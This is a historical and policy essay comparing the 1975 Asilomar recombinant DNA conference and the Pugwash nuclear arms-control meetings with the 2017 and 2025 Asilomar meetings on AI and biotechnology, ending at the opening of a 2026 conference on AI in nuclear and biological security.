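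Many participants also feared that if they did not restrain themselves, politicians would do it for them, and less flexibly. In one sense they succeeded, because Congress debated bills but never passed a law on recombinant DNA. Local politicians, however, did intervene. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard's plans for a new laboratory alarmed Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 the city council stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders. The board let the research go ahead, on stricter terms than the NIH had set.

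This local history also helps explain why private companies behaved well, which NIH funding cannot explain. The guidelines did not bind companies, but Grace found that companies apparently always followed them, and she attributes this mainly to social pressure. Scheffler adds that biotechnology firms around Boston came to prefer towns with rules, because investing under a clear local law was safer than risking a sudden public outcry. About ninety communities in the area had such rules by 2024. Commercial work soon made up 95% or more of the technique's use, so the usual account of Asilomar, in which scientists and their funder settled the matter between them, omits most of the work that needed governing.

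### The critics

The most obvious objection is that the scientists were judging their own work. Science for the People, a left-wing group with several molecular biologists among its members, argued in an open letter to the participants that they could not regulate the field wisely alone and that the public had to take part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Time's *Doomsday* quoted a later critic as saying that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the group's own magazine, observed that molecular biologists were by then briefing Wall Street and that two universities had applied for patents.

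Some of the scientists' own recollections support the charge. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and fellow organiser Maxine Singer noticed colleagues who thought their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had made the original telephone call, said he would probably have explained his worries away if his own research had been at stake. The organisers also kept tight control, continuing to edit the statement after the vote and declining to publish one working group's dissent at length beside the main recommendations. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists with a wider view.

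Others objected to the agenda, from which the organisers had excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who later sat on the Cambridge review board, complained that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do, which left out commercial uses and misuse. One working group warned about weapons and recommended a treaty to ban them, but the full conference did not take this up. A year later the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few people doubted the technology's potential for deliberate misuse.

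The conference had asked how to do the work safely, but Robert Sinsheimer, who attended it and chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, questioned whether people should do the work at all. No grade of laboratory safety could therefore satisfy him. Time described his fear of breaching an "evolutionary barrier" that keeps different kinds of creature from mixing their genes. *Tinkering with genes* (Dixon, 1975) reported that he told American geneticists in August 1975 that humanity had not yet earned the right to try genetic engineering.

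### The defenders' reply

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, answered many of these criticisms. They said the organisers had deliberately left out ethics because there was little time and because applications such as altering human beings seemed too speculative to discuss when laboratory safety was urgent. In an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the organiser of a reunion in 2000 reported that its participants held a similar view. They thought the original meeting had succeeded only because it kept to safety, but also that a group dominated by scientists was too self-interested to settle the wider questions that had since arisen.

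This is a fair defence of leaving out human genetic engineering, but it works less well for weapons, which were not a distant prospect. States had already negotiated the BWC, which came into force a month after the conference. The organisers could reasonably have left weapons to the diplomats, but laboratory containment would not stop a government that wanted to break the treaty.

The defenders' better argument is that the rules changed as scientists learned more. In 1977, participants at a meeting at Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978. Berg and Singer wrote that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health, and that most of the work needed no special permission. Biologists had also found that genes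 move between species in nature, which greatly weakened Sinsheimer's warning. Berg and Singer contrast these changing rules with laws that stay strict long after a danger has proved small.

Scheffler, citing the historian Charles Weiner, offers a less flattering explanation, linking the relaxation of federal rules to the Reagan administration's enthusiasm for deregulation. That may explain some of the later changes, but the first big one came more than two years before Reagan took office.

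The good safety record is weaker evidence of the conference's success than its admirers sometimes suggest. The feared organisms never appeared, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have stopped them. Grace thinks they would have helped somewhat, but she is unsure whether the scientists would have given up a large part of their field if the risk had looked worse and the evidence had stayed weak. The rules turned out stricter than necessary, so the scientists' self-interest did not weaken them too much. The guidelines also forced many newcomers with sloppy habits to handle microbes more carefully, which was useful whether or not the danger was real.

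### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Grace made this comparison in 2015, and two of the differences she found have since narrowed. She wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI, and that most of those efforts concerned dangers at least fifteen years away. By 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies were themselves warning about biological weapons, and experts at the meetings were discussing models already in use.

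Agreement among the handful of companies that build frontier models would not cover everyone who matters, although their chief scientists are fewer than the scientists who met at Asilomar. Universities and start-ups also make biological AI tools, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can run it. The companies that control the strongest models are also commercial rivals. Rees expected competition and commercial pressure to make a new Asilomar harder, and a company that pauses for eight months may lose customers as well as a publication.

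AI is a much less specific practice than gene splicing. The 1974 letter could name two kinds of experiment, and a biologist would know whether to stop. AI developers cannot draw up so short a list, because a general-purpose model is dual-use, but they can classify its capabilities. "If–then" thresholds are the closest equivalent to the 1975 scale, because they also require stricter safeguards when the estimated danger is higher. But biologists in the 1970s were studying a bacterium that stayed much the same, and their findings were mostly reassuring, whereas AI developers keep replacing the models they have tested. A scale for AI would have to tighten as readily as it loosened, and the history of recombinant DNA offers little precedent for tightening.

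AI has no equivalent of the NIH. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder can make safety a condition of their work. In Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, companies even provide funding instead of receiving public money. Public funders have more influence over university laboratories that build biological AI tools, so the 1975 arrangement could be copied most directly there.

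The biologists restrained themselves partly to keep lawmakers out, whereas the three AI executives asked for laws against the misuse of their products. They may mean it, and they may also prefer a law to a voluntary promise because it would bind their competitors too. Either way, the threat of a law gives companies less reason to accept voluntary rules. An actual law could enforce the rules, as the NIH did through its grants, and could also cover companies that don't depend on grants.

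The largest difference is that the Asilomar organisers left weapons off the agenda, so their rules guarded against accidents and relied on researchers wanting to follow them. Safeguards against misuse have to work against people who are trying to get round them, and nothing in the 1975 experience tested that. AI in nuclear command is closer to the original problem, since the main fear there is error by people who mean to be careful. But armed forces own the software and keep its design secret, so outsiders cannot sort it into classes of risk as the biologists sorted their experiments.

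## How did scientists' meetings influence nuclear arms control?

The biologists at Asilomar left weapons off their agenda, but physicists had by then been meeting to discuss them for almost twenty years. Changing how they worked would not have been enough, because governments owned the bombs. Their best-known effort is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, a series of private meetings that began in 1957 and continues today. Pugwash also took part in the laureates' assemblies of 2025 and 2026. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its longtime president, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Its supporters credit it with helping to bring about several treaties, which is plausible but hard to prove.

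### From a manifesto to a meeting

On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell described the likely effects of nuclear war in a BBC radio broadcast. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the first step towards preventing it was an authoritative statement of scientific opinion. On 9 July 1955 he presented such a statement to reporters in London, signed by eleven people, including Albert Einstein, who had died that April.

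*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called for an end to war itself. The signatories expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once fighting started, because whichever side built them would win. They still favoured an agreement to give up nuclear weapons as a first step, because it would ease tension and the fear of surprise attack. But one signatory, the French Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", and another, the American geneticist Hermann Muller, insisted on balanced cuts in all armaments.

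The signatories also asked scientists to meet. Rotblat (2001) recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin, who died in 1953. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born businessman, offered to host a conference in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, 22 scientists attended in July 1957. They came from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and non-aligned countries. Scientific Russia names four Soviet participants, including Aleksandr Topchiev, a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, one of the Academy's administrators.

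The organisers invited people by name and asked them to speak for themselves, not for their governments, which let governments disown whatever the participants agreed. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Freeman Dyson described the August 1962 conference in Cambridge, England, as small, informal and devoted to one subject, like most of the earlier ones (Dyson, 1962). Participants generally avoided publicity.

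### How an idea could reach a government

Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who led the Soviet group, wrote in a 1972 report to the Academy that the meetings were valuable because people who knew the problems well could "unofficially inform those government bodies" responsible for them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found the report in a Moscow archive and quotes it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). He adds that respect for scientists gave them privileged access to Soviet leaders, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

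Many of the Americans were nevertheless well connected. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues report in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019) that these scientists at times stayed in close contact with the White House, partly so that foreign participants would take them seriously. The State Department was warier, and in the early 1960s it barred advisers to the government's arms control agency from holding bilateral talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

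A smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash met in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Its American members included Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a professor and later President Nixon's national security adviser. The Americans had met officials in Washington on 5 December. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of the group thought the most useful result would be a Soviet agreement to hold official talks. A National Security Council note (1967) called Millionshchikov's agreement to meet the Americans "a sign of interest" but warned that it might be a "fishing expedition".

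The American minutes, in the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, record the chemist Paul Doty saying that his group's views were close to the administration's but that they would speak as individuals. He wanted both sides to agree on what was driving the arms race before they discussed remedies. For this they needed common terms. Wiesner described a force just large enough to retaliate, which he called a "minimum deterrent" and his hosts called a "minimum umbrella". He had once thought of 100 to 200 rockets on each side. He reasoned that with that many, each country would feel safe even if it had badly miscounted the other's.

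The Soviet participants questioned the proposal. Kapitsa asked whether the United States would accept such cuts when it had refused to sign a convention against chemical weapons. Aleksandr Shchukin, an engineer, disputed the American claim that missile defences had led the United States to put several warheads on each missile. George Rathjens replied that the claim was true, but conceded that his country might be overreacting. An official negotiator would have found that hard to admit. Wiesner and Millionshchikov agreed to leave specific numbers to their governments.

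The meeting also went ahead despite the Vietnam War, and discussion of the war took up the whole second day. Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the war threatened to bring the two countries into a military confrontation. Doty answered that the nuclear age would outlast the war. The war had not ended contact between the two groups, but Doty had opened the meeting by regretting that they had not kept in close touch for three years.

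### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

By the late 1950s many people feared radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. The main obstacle to banning all tests was that underground explosions can look like earthquakes in readings from distant instruments. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared the inspectors would spy.

At a private Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists discussed sealed, unmanned stations, or "black boxes", that would record tremors on each country's territory and reduce the need for visits by inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December and suggested three places for stations.

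Kennedy's reply of 28 December shows how little the scientists' talks could settle. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves and that "none were seismologists". The two leaders also disagreed about who had proposed the plan for seismic stations. Khrushchev had called it a British proposal that the United States accepted, while Kennedy had heard that it was Soviet. Kennedy also objected that the three stations would be outside the main earthquake zones, where they could help detect tremors but not tell an earthquake from a bomb. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of them, but he would not accept more than two or three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted eight to ten.

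The governments never closed that gap. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. British Pugwash (2025) says the 1962 meeting and the discussions that followed influenced the signing. They may have helped keep the negotiations going, but the treaty did not need black boxes because it did not cover the underground tests that the boxes were meant to detect.

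Evangelista credits the scientists with more influence than this one exchange would justify. *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of his 1999 book, says he follows Khrushchev's changing approach to the test ban in great detail and argues that movements that crossed borders influenced both governments. In his 2023 lecture, he also lists other causes: the cost of the arms race and a genuine fear of war, which weighed mainly on Moscow, and popular activism, which weighed mainly on Washington.

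The test ban treaty also had other causes. Khrushchev wrote that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of testing. Scientists also campaigned in public. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, an appeal that the chemist Linus Pauling started in 1957 gained 2,000 American signatures in two weeks and 11,000 worldwide within months. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* calls the "Ban the Bomb" marches a major impetus for the treaty. Even if scientists did a great deal to bring about the test ban, it is hard to say how much of that they did at Pugwash.

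### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

Scientists' contacts probably mattered more to the treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. American scientists had come to think such defences were dangerous for two reasons. If one country built a defence, its rival's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, a defence would also give an advantage to whichever side attacked first.

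Suppose a country can intercept 200 missiles. This defence barely matters against a full attack by 1,000. But if the country strikes first and destroys 750 of its enemy's 1,000 missiles on the ground, it can intercept most of the remaining 250. Each government then has a reason to fire before the other.

Soviet scientists did not accept this at first, and Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an attack seemed imminent. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, Millionshchikov argued for Soviet missile defences. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study that tests Evangelista's account, Rani finds that Millionshchikov was more sympathetic to the American view later that year, after further informal meetings. The evidence comes from two American scientists who saw him before and after. In *Arms Control Physics*,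 Frank von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, later helped persuade their government.

The Americans had also changed their position. At the 1967 meeting in Moscow, a Soviet participant named Khvostov welcomed their willingness to discuss limits on offensive and defensive missiles together, which he considered new since the Udaipur meeting. The Soviet agenda for the Moscow meeting already included ways of keeping missile defences "thin".

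Official talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in late 1969. According to Nazarkin (2021), the two governments did not agree until May 1971 to focus on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences. They signed it in 1972. It allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and a missile base, and in 1974 they reduced the limit to one site.

Evangelista argues that the scientists had a real influence on the decision. They had personal and institutional ties to the few leaders who made it, including Leonid Brezhnev, and Soviet officials began to use the argument about stability in the same years that scientists were making it. Evangelista considers the leaders' other motives too weak to explain the decision.

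Rani has some confidence that the meetings changed the minds of influential Soviet scientists, who otherwise had little chance to question Americans in person. It is much less certain that the scientists then influenced Brezhnev, because few records survive of what anyone advised him. Soviet leaders could have heard the same argument from American officials. They may also have decided that missile defence would not work, in which case they would lose little by giving it up and would gain an agreement they wanted anyway. Rani thinks this explanation and Evangelista's are about equally likely.

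National interest is also a good explanation. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) says that Moscow had a strong reason to enter the talks because it wanted to avoid a more intense missile race. According to National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon's officials valued the treaty because it could check the Soviet nuclear threat. Neither motive rules out a role for the scientists. Wanting to avoid a race is a reason to limit defences only if you believe that defences drive the race, and the American scientists had spent years explaining that they do.

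The treaty's benefits were also narrower than its reputation suggests. Rani credits it with improving relations and making later agreements easier, but doubts that it slowed the arms race much, because the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

### The sceptics' case

Some Americans called Pugwash a Communist front, and some Soviet hawks thought it helped Western imperialism. The American charge had some basis. The Soviet government chose who could attend, watched the delegation and at first hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. Evangelista identifies one Soviet participant as a KGB agent. Control had loosened by the time missile defence came up at the conferences, but Soviet participants were still not free to say what they liked, even when they were invited as individuals.

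This control may also have helped the ideas reach Soviet leaders. A government that monitors a meeting closely learns what people said there, and Evangelista suggests that the KGB agent could have reported directly to the leadership. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that after 1989 advocates of disarmament in Moscow were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted. When the state was more centralised, scientists had fewer people to persuade, but they had influence only as long as the leader favoured them.

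A more damaging objection is that most claims of success come from people who took part. In his 1972 report, Millionshchikov linked Pugwash proposals to six agreements, including the NPT, the BWC and both treaties discussed here, but he was asking the state to keep supporting his group. Rotblat wrote much of the movement's history. In the 2019 review forum, Lodovica Clavarino describes a 2018 collection as the first attempt by scholars outside the movement to study it as history. Independent evidence is also scarce. Notes of a 1994 interview, Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the Soviet archives contained less than Evangelista might have hoped.

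People also remember the treaties better than the failures. Rani chose the ABM case because it looked like a big win, and a historian of arms control replied that such a case is little evidence of how a typical dialogue turns out. The manifesto's signatories had wanted to end war, which Pugwash did not do. Doty told the Moscow meeting that the goal of complete disarmament had not proved useful. Japanese members still wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but by the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates were discussing how to make deterrence more stable. The three-day Moscow meeting also produced no way out of the Vietnam War, which the United States fought until 1973.

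These objections weaken the broad claim that Pugwash produced the treaties. They weaken the narrower claim about Soviet scientists and missile defence much less, because the minutes and the recollections are consistent with each other.

### Persuading governments instead of changing their own work

No one at the Moscow meeting could halt a missile programme. Wiesner said the most the participants could do was tell their governments that the matter was urgent and recommend talks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty more than four years later. In 1974, by contrast, the biologists could stop their experiments as soon as they agreed to, and the NIH could then write their conclusions into its grants. The NIH issued its guidelines sixteen months after Asilomar.

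Pugwash's members therefore needed access to leaders, enough meetings to build trust, and a moment when governments already had their own reasons to agree. The biologists could largely do without these conditions. AI companies can restrict their own models, as the biologists restricted their own experiments, but experts who worry about AI in nuclear command have to persuade governments, as the physicists did.

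The physicists' goal was also more ambitious than laboratory rules, because the ABM Treaty limited the weapons of two hostile states. The treaty lasted only as long as both governments wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

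## What did the later Asilomar meetings on AI and biotechnology produce?

In January 2017, AI researchers and entrepreneurs met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles for their field. In February 2025, a larger and more mixed group met there to discuss biotechnology and published 27 separate statements, each endorsed by only some of the participants. None of these texts is binding, and neither meeting had a funder like the NIH or the access to leaders that Pugwash had built up. The two groups required very different levels of support before publishing a text, which affected how much they could ask for in it.

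### How the 2017 principles came about

The Future of Life Institute held its Beneficial AI conference on 5–8 January 2017. More than 100 people attended, including economists, lawyers and philosophers, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Cambridge research centre CSER (2017) reported that its co-founder, the astronomer Martin Rees, took part.

The organisers did much of the drafting before the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, listed the views they found and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups criticised the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers finally surveyed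 all the participants on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

Five of the 23 principles relate most directly to catastrophic risk or to races between developers or states. Many of the others concern privacy, research funding, sharing the wealth AI creates and similar matters.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Race Avoidance (5) | Teams developing AI should cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety |
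| AI Arms Race (18) | States should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
| Risks (21) | People should plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, in proportion to their expected impact |
| Recursive Self-Improvement (22) | AI that could rapidly improve or copy itself needs strict safety and control measures |
| Common Good (23) | Superintelligence should benefit all humanity rather than one state or organisation |

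*Paraphrased from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).*

None of the principles mentions nuclear or biological weapons, although the one on risks is broad enough to cover both. The risk principle resembles the 1975 rule on containment but has no scale of precautions, so an AI developer who accepted it would still have had to decide alone which precautions were proportionate.

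The broad wording also let people agree to the same sentence for opposite reasons. One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who signed, took this to mean that researchers should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Computer scientist Dan Weld also signed, but disliked the suggestion that superhuman AI was close and thought it distracted from nearer problems. He was much more worried that a terrorist would use an AI system to kill people, a concern closer to what experts have discussed since 2023.

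The institute then published the principles as an open letter, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed. The signatories included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. More than two thirds of the signatories did not research AI or robotics, so the total is better evidence of public interest than of what developers intended to do.

### What can be traced to the principles

The organisers set modest aims for the principles, writing in the *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that they should provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". The Future of Life Institute now calls them one of the most influential sets of principles for governing AI. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan (2024), two Canadian scholars who are highly critical of the process, accept part of this claim, writing that the principles helped set the agenda for later statements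 on AI ethics. In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles, though it created no legal duties. Further influence is hard to establish, because governments, companies and campaigners were all writing lists of AI principles in those years, and similar wording about safety or privacy does not prove that one list borrowed from another.

The clearest link is to the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It quoted the 2017 principle that advanced AI requires "commensurate care and resources" and said this level of planning was not happening. Six years after the conference, its organisers thought developers were not following one of its main conclusions. The institute asked for a pause only after companies had built products around the technology and were competing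 to sell them, whereas the biologists had paused their experiments before they met to write rules.

The principle on arms races depended on governments, which had not signed it. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and United Nations officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

Blue and Hogan object that an invitation-only meeting let the people who build AI decide what the public debate should be about. They also find the principles vague and ask, for instance, what makes an exchange between researchers and policymakers "healthy". This second complaint is fair and applies to most of the principles in the table. Their claim that the process strengthened industry's control over AI governance is harder to reconcile with the 2023 letter, which asked companies to stop some of their most valuable work.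 But the letter still left laboratories and outside experts to write the safety rules during the pause.

### A summit without a common statement

The organisers of the 2025 summit, the Spirit of Asilomar, wanted a wider group of participants. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, worked with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia to bring together about 300 people from six continents on 23–26 February. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the participants included social scientists, artists, activists and members of Indigenous communities. About a fifth were early-career researchers.

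They divided their time among five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, which scientists build from parts, and mirror life
- engineered organisms used outside the laboratory
- the public's part in the future of biotechnology

Cobb, a biologist and historian who attended, says it soon became clear that participants could not adopt even one position paper per theme. Instead, they drafted almost 30 statements and revised them online over the next three months. The organisers called these "entreaties", meaning earnest requests for consideration, so that people could support one without agreeing with every detail.

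An entreaty could be published only if at least 30 participants signed it as authors or endorsers, according to Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. That was about 10% of the people at the summit. Since authors counted, a working group of 20 needed only ten more names. The rule didn't count opposition, so an entreaty could pass even if everyone who hadn't signed it rejected it, and two contradictory entreaties could both pass. In practice, the two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation, an especially divisive subject, each set out the arguments on both sides.

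Twenty-seven entreaties met the threshold, and Rice's library published them in June 2025.

### What the entreaties ask for

Cobb considers the entreaty on AI the most detailed. Yana Bromberg, Russ Altman and Michael Imperiale led the work on it. Imperiale is the microbiologist who doubts that a chatbot could easily lead a beginner to a working virus, so people can evidently support safeguards without believing the most alarming claims.

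Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes several of the proposals. One would sort models into risk levels, similar to laboratory biosafety levels, and set access to each model accordingly. This is a form of managed access, in which only verified users can reach the more dangerous tools or data. Another concerns nucleic acid synthesis screening, the checks that DNA and RNA makers carry out on orders and customers. Screening would have to recognise harmful new designs produced by AI as well as sequences already known to be dangerous. Manufacturers would also keep confidential records of orders, and developers would build in safeguards that make a model's output easier to trace.

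The working group on data had a recent reason not to rely on a single safeguard. The developers of one large genetic model had left out data on certain viruses as a precaution, but within a month of the model's publication a user had undone this and released the altered version. The entreaty therefore says that access levels would not be enough by themselves. Bromberg and colleagues (2025), in *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, also acknowledge that many of the safeguards experts recommend do not yet exist or lack adequate testing. They want regulations and incentives to get the effective ones used, and consistent rules across countries.

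The entreaty *Condemning and Making Obsolete Biological Weapons* opposes the development, stockpiling and use of these weapons. David Relman, who tests chatbots for AI companies, and Andrew Weber chaired the discussions behind it. In 1975 the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, although many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had largely dealt with the subject. Cobb says that members of the Soviet delegation at that year's Asilomar meeting were involved in the programme.

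Governments that join the BWC have already agreed to most of the requests in this entreaty. An appeal from 30 or more scientists is unlikely to sway a government that is willing to break a treaty. Yousif Shamoo, a Rice University biologist who worked on the theme, nevertheless told Cernea Clark that a clear condemnation was worth having. The condemnation might matter most to researchers, because a secret weapons programme has to recruit them.

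### Why mirror life was easier than AI

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and almost entirely left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not control it. No one has made such an organism, and most experts think it is between ten and thirty years away.

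In December 2024, ten weeks before the summit, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards mirror life in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They included Endy, Relman and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who came to the summit. According to Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and Adamala belonged to a team that had won about $4 million in 2019 to pursue a mirror cell. The scientists also had an organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to investigate and publicise the danger.

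The AI discussions were at a much earlier stage. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, reports that some participants thought AI was hype, while others already used it and feared that someone would misuse their tools. Some saw no new risks, and a few opposed any regulation. The organisers had planned four working groups on AI, but only two met.

Preparation explains part of the difference, but mirror life is also much easier to renounce. It is a single kind of organism that does not exist, and chemists could give it up and still make individual mirror molecules for medicines. The participants already had AI in their own laboratories, and one expected it to play a part in 90% of biotechnology development within ten years. Scientists could warn against mirror life by specifying exactly what not to build, as the 1974 letter had, but any such warning about AI would also cover tools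 that biologists value.

Even on mirror life, agreement was incomplete. Zadeh reports that by April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed an entreaty for governance to prevent anyone from creating mirror life. This was probably the summit's own entreaty. If so, it had about three times the endorsements it needed, but the number of endorsers was only about a third of the number of attendees.

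Other scientists reject the warning altogether. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror organisms to do badly because they would have little food and much competition. He also worries that imposing restrictions 25 years ahead of the danger would prevent useful discoveries. Alexander Titus, who sits on an American commission on biotechnology, thinks the issue distracts from real biological threats. The mirror ribosome, a molecular machine for making mirror proteins, is the hardest case for a ban. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has worked towards one for a decade. It might speed up drug discovery, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

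### What followed on mirror life

Scientists continued the discussion elsewhere, with meetings planned in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, according to slides published by the National Academies. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where even experts were deeply uncertain about the risks, but participants agreed that rules should come before any breakthrough. In March 2026, a scientific advisory board to the United Nations Secretary-General asked scientists to define clear red lines. UNESCO, the UN agency for science and culture, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Many of the scientists planned to meet in Singapore in September 2026 to discuss where the red lines should be.

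The December 2024 warning probably did more to bring this about than the summit. The summit gave the warning a larger audience and more signatures, but no way to enforce a moratorium. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological security at King's College London, told Zadeh that the effort should now focus on funders and academic publishers, since scientists cannot build careers without them. That would give funders and publishers much the same role as the NIH had in the 1970s, but it would not stop a privately funded laboratory that did not want to publish.

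### The critics who were there

Naomi Kosmehl attended as an early-career participant from Save Our Seeds, an advocacy group critical of genetic engineering. She had expected biologists to draw lessons from the past 50 years, but she writes that many discussed how to win public trust without asking why they had lost it. They saw danger in "bad actors" from outside but hardly any in their own work. She says participants from poorer countries had no part in organising the working groups. One group proposed safety levels for releasing engineered organisms into the environment, and by the last day some members wanted to drop the word "safety" from the name so that it would also reflect the benefits.

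Her organisation's views no doubt influenced what she noticed, but more sympathetic participants made some similar observations. Cobb heard hardly anyone criticise the biotechnology industry directly. He adds that the summit avoided serious debate about experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, even though the organisers had proposed the subject. Abugu (2025), a plant scientist in the same early-career group, valued the summit highly but agreed that it had not produced consensus. The French publication Inf'OGM criticised the summit as a closed-door event with selected participants, like its 1975 predecessor.

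Campos had anticipated some of this in his opening speech, where he acknowledged that people remember 1975 as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of research, or an elitist attempt to avoid oversight. He said the organisers had chosen the participants partly in response to such criticisms. Endy told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the organisers had deliberately brought in younger people from around the world. Cernea Clark, writing for Rice's own magazine, says the meeting made room for dissent from the start.

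This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the summit excluded people, and Kosmehl's own presence supports it, but it answers her complaint about complacency less well. Inviting more people does not make biologists examine their own experiments more critically, and the entreaty rule never required supporters of a technology to respond to its critics.

### Near-unanimity or a named minority

Under the 90% rule of 2017, 31 of 300 participants could have blocked a statement on AI, whereas 30 of 300 were enough to publish a statement under the 2025 rule.

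The 90% rule suits a field that wants to show it shares some basic values. A government can assume that few people at the conference objected to the 2017 principles, but the principles do not specify which models to restrict or who should have access. The AI entreaty addresses these questions. If it had needed 90% support, the participants who opposed all regulation and those who saw no new risks might have blocked it. However, an official cannot tell whether the entreaty represents the field or a determined tenth of the participants.

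The 2025 organisers deliberately gave up the single topic and narrow circle of specialists that had helped the biologists agree on detailed rules in 1975. With little extra work, they could have made the entreaties more useful to officials by also asking participants which ones they opposed and publishing the numbers.

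## What happened at the April 2026 Asilomar conference?

The conference "Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares" took place at Asilomar on 8 and 9 April 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) devoted all of it to nuclear and biological security. The organisers of earlier Asilomar meetings had left weapons off the agenda or treated them as one theme among several. Ten weeks after the conference, CNS published seven principles for governing AI in these fields. The organisers adopted the text themselves, whereas participants had approved the 2017 principles in a survey and signed the 2025 entreaties.

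### Two days at Asilomar

According to CNS, the participants aimed to define the risks that AI poses to nuclear and biological security, and to identify the research and rules that would keep people in control. George C. Lee II provided the funding. He graduated in 1988 from Middlebury, the college CNS belongs to, and appears to be the George Lee of Goldman Sachs who spoke on the first afternoon.

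The first session was about the risks. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave the keynote speech. In the programme, CNS then gave a panel four groups of questions:

- How has AI changed the technical barriers for a state that wants nuclear weapons?
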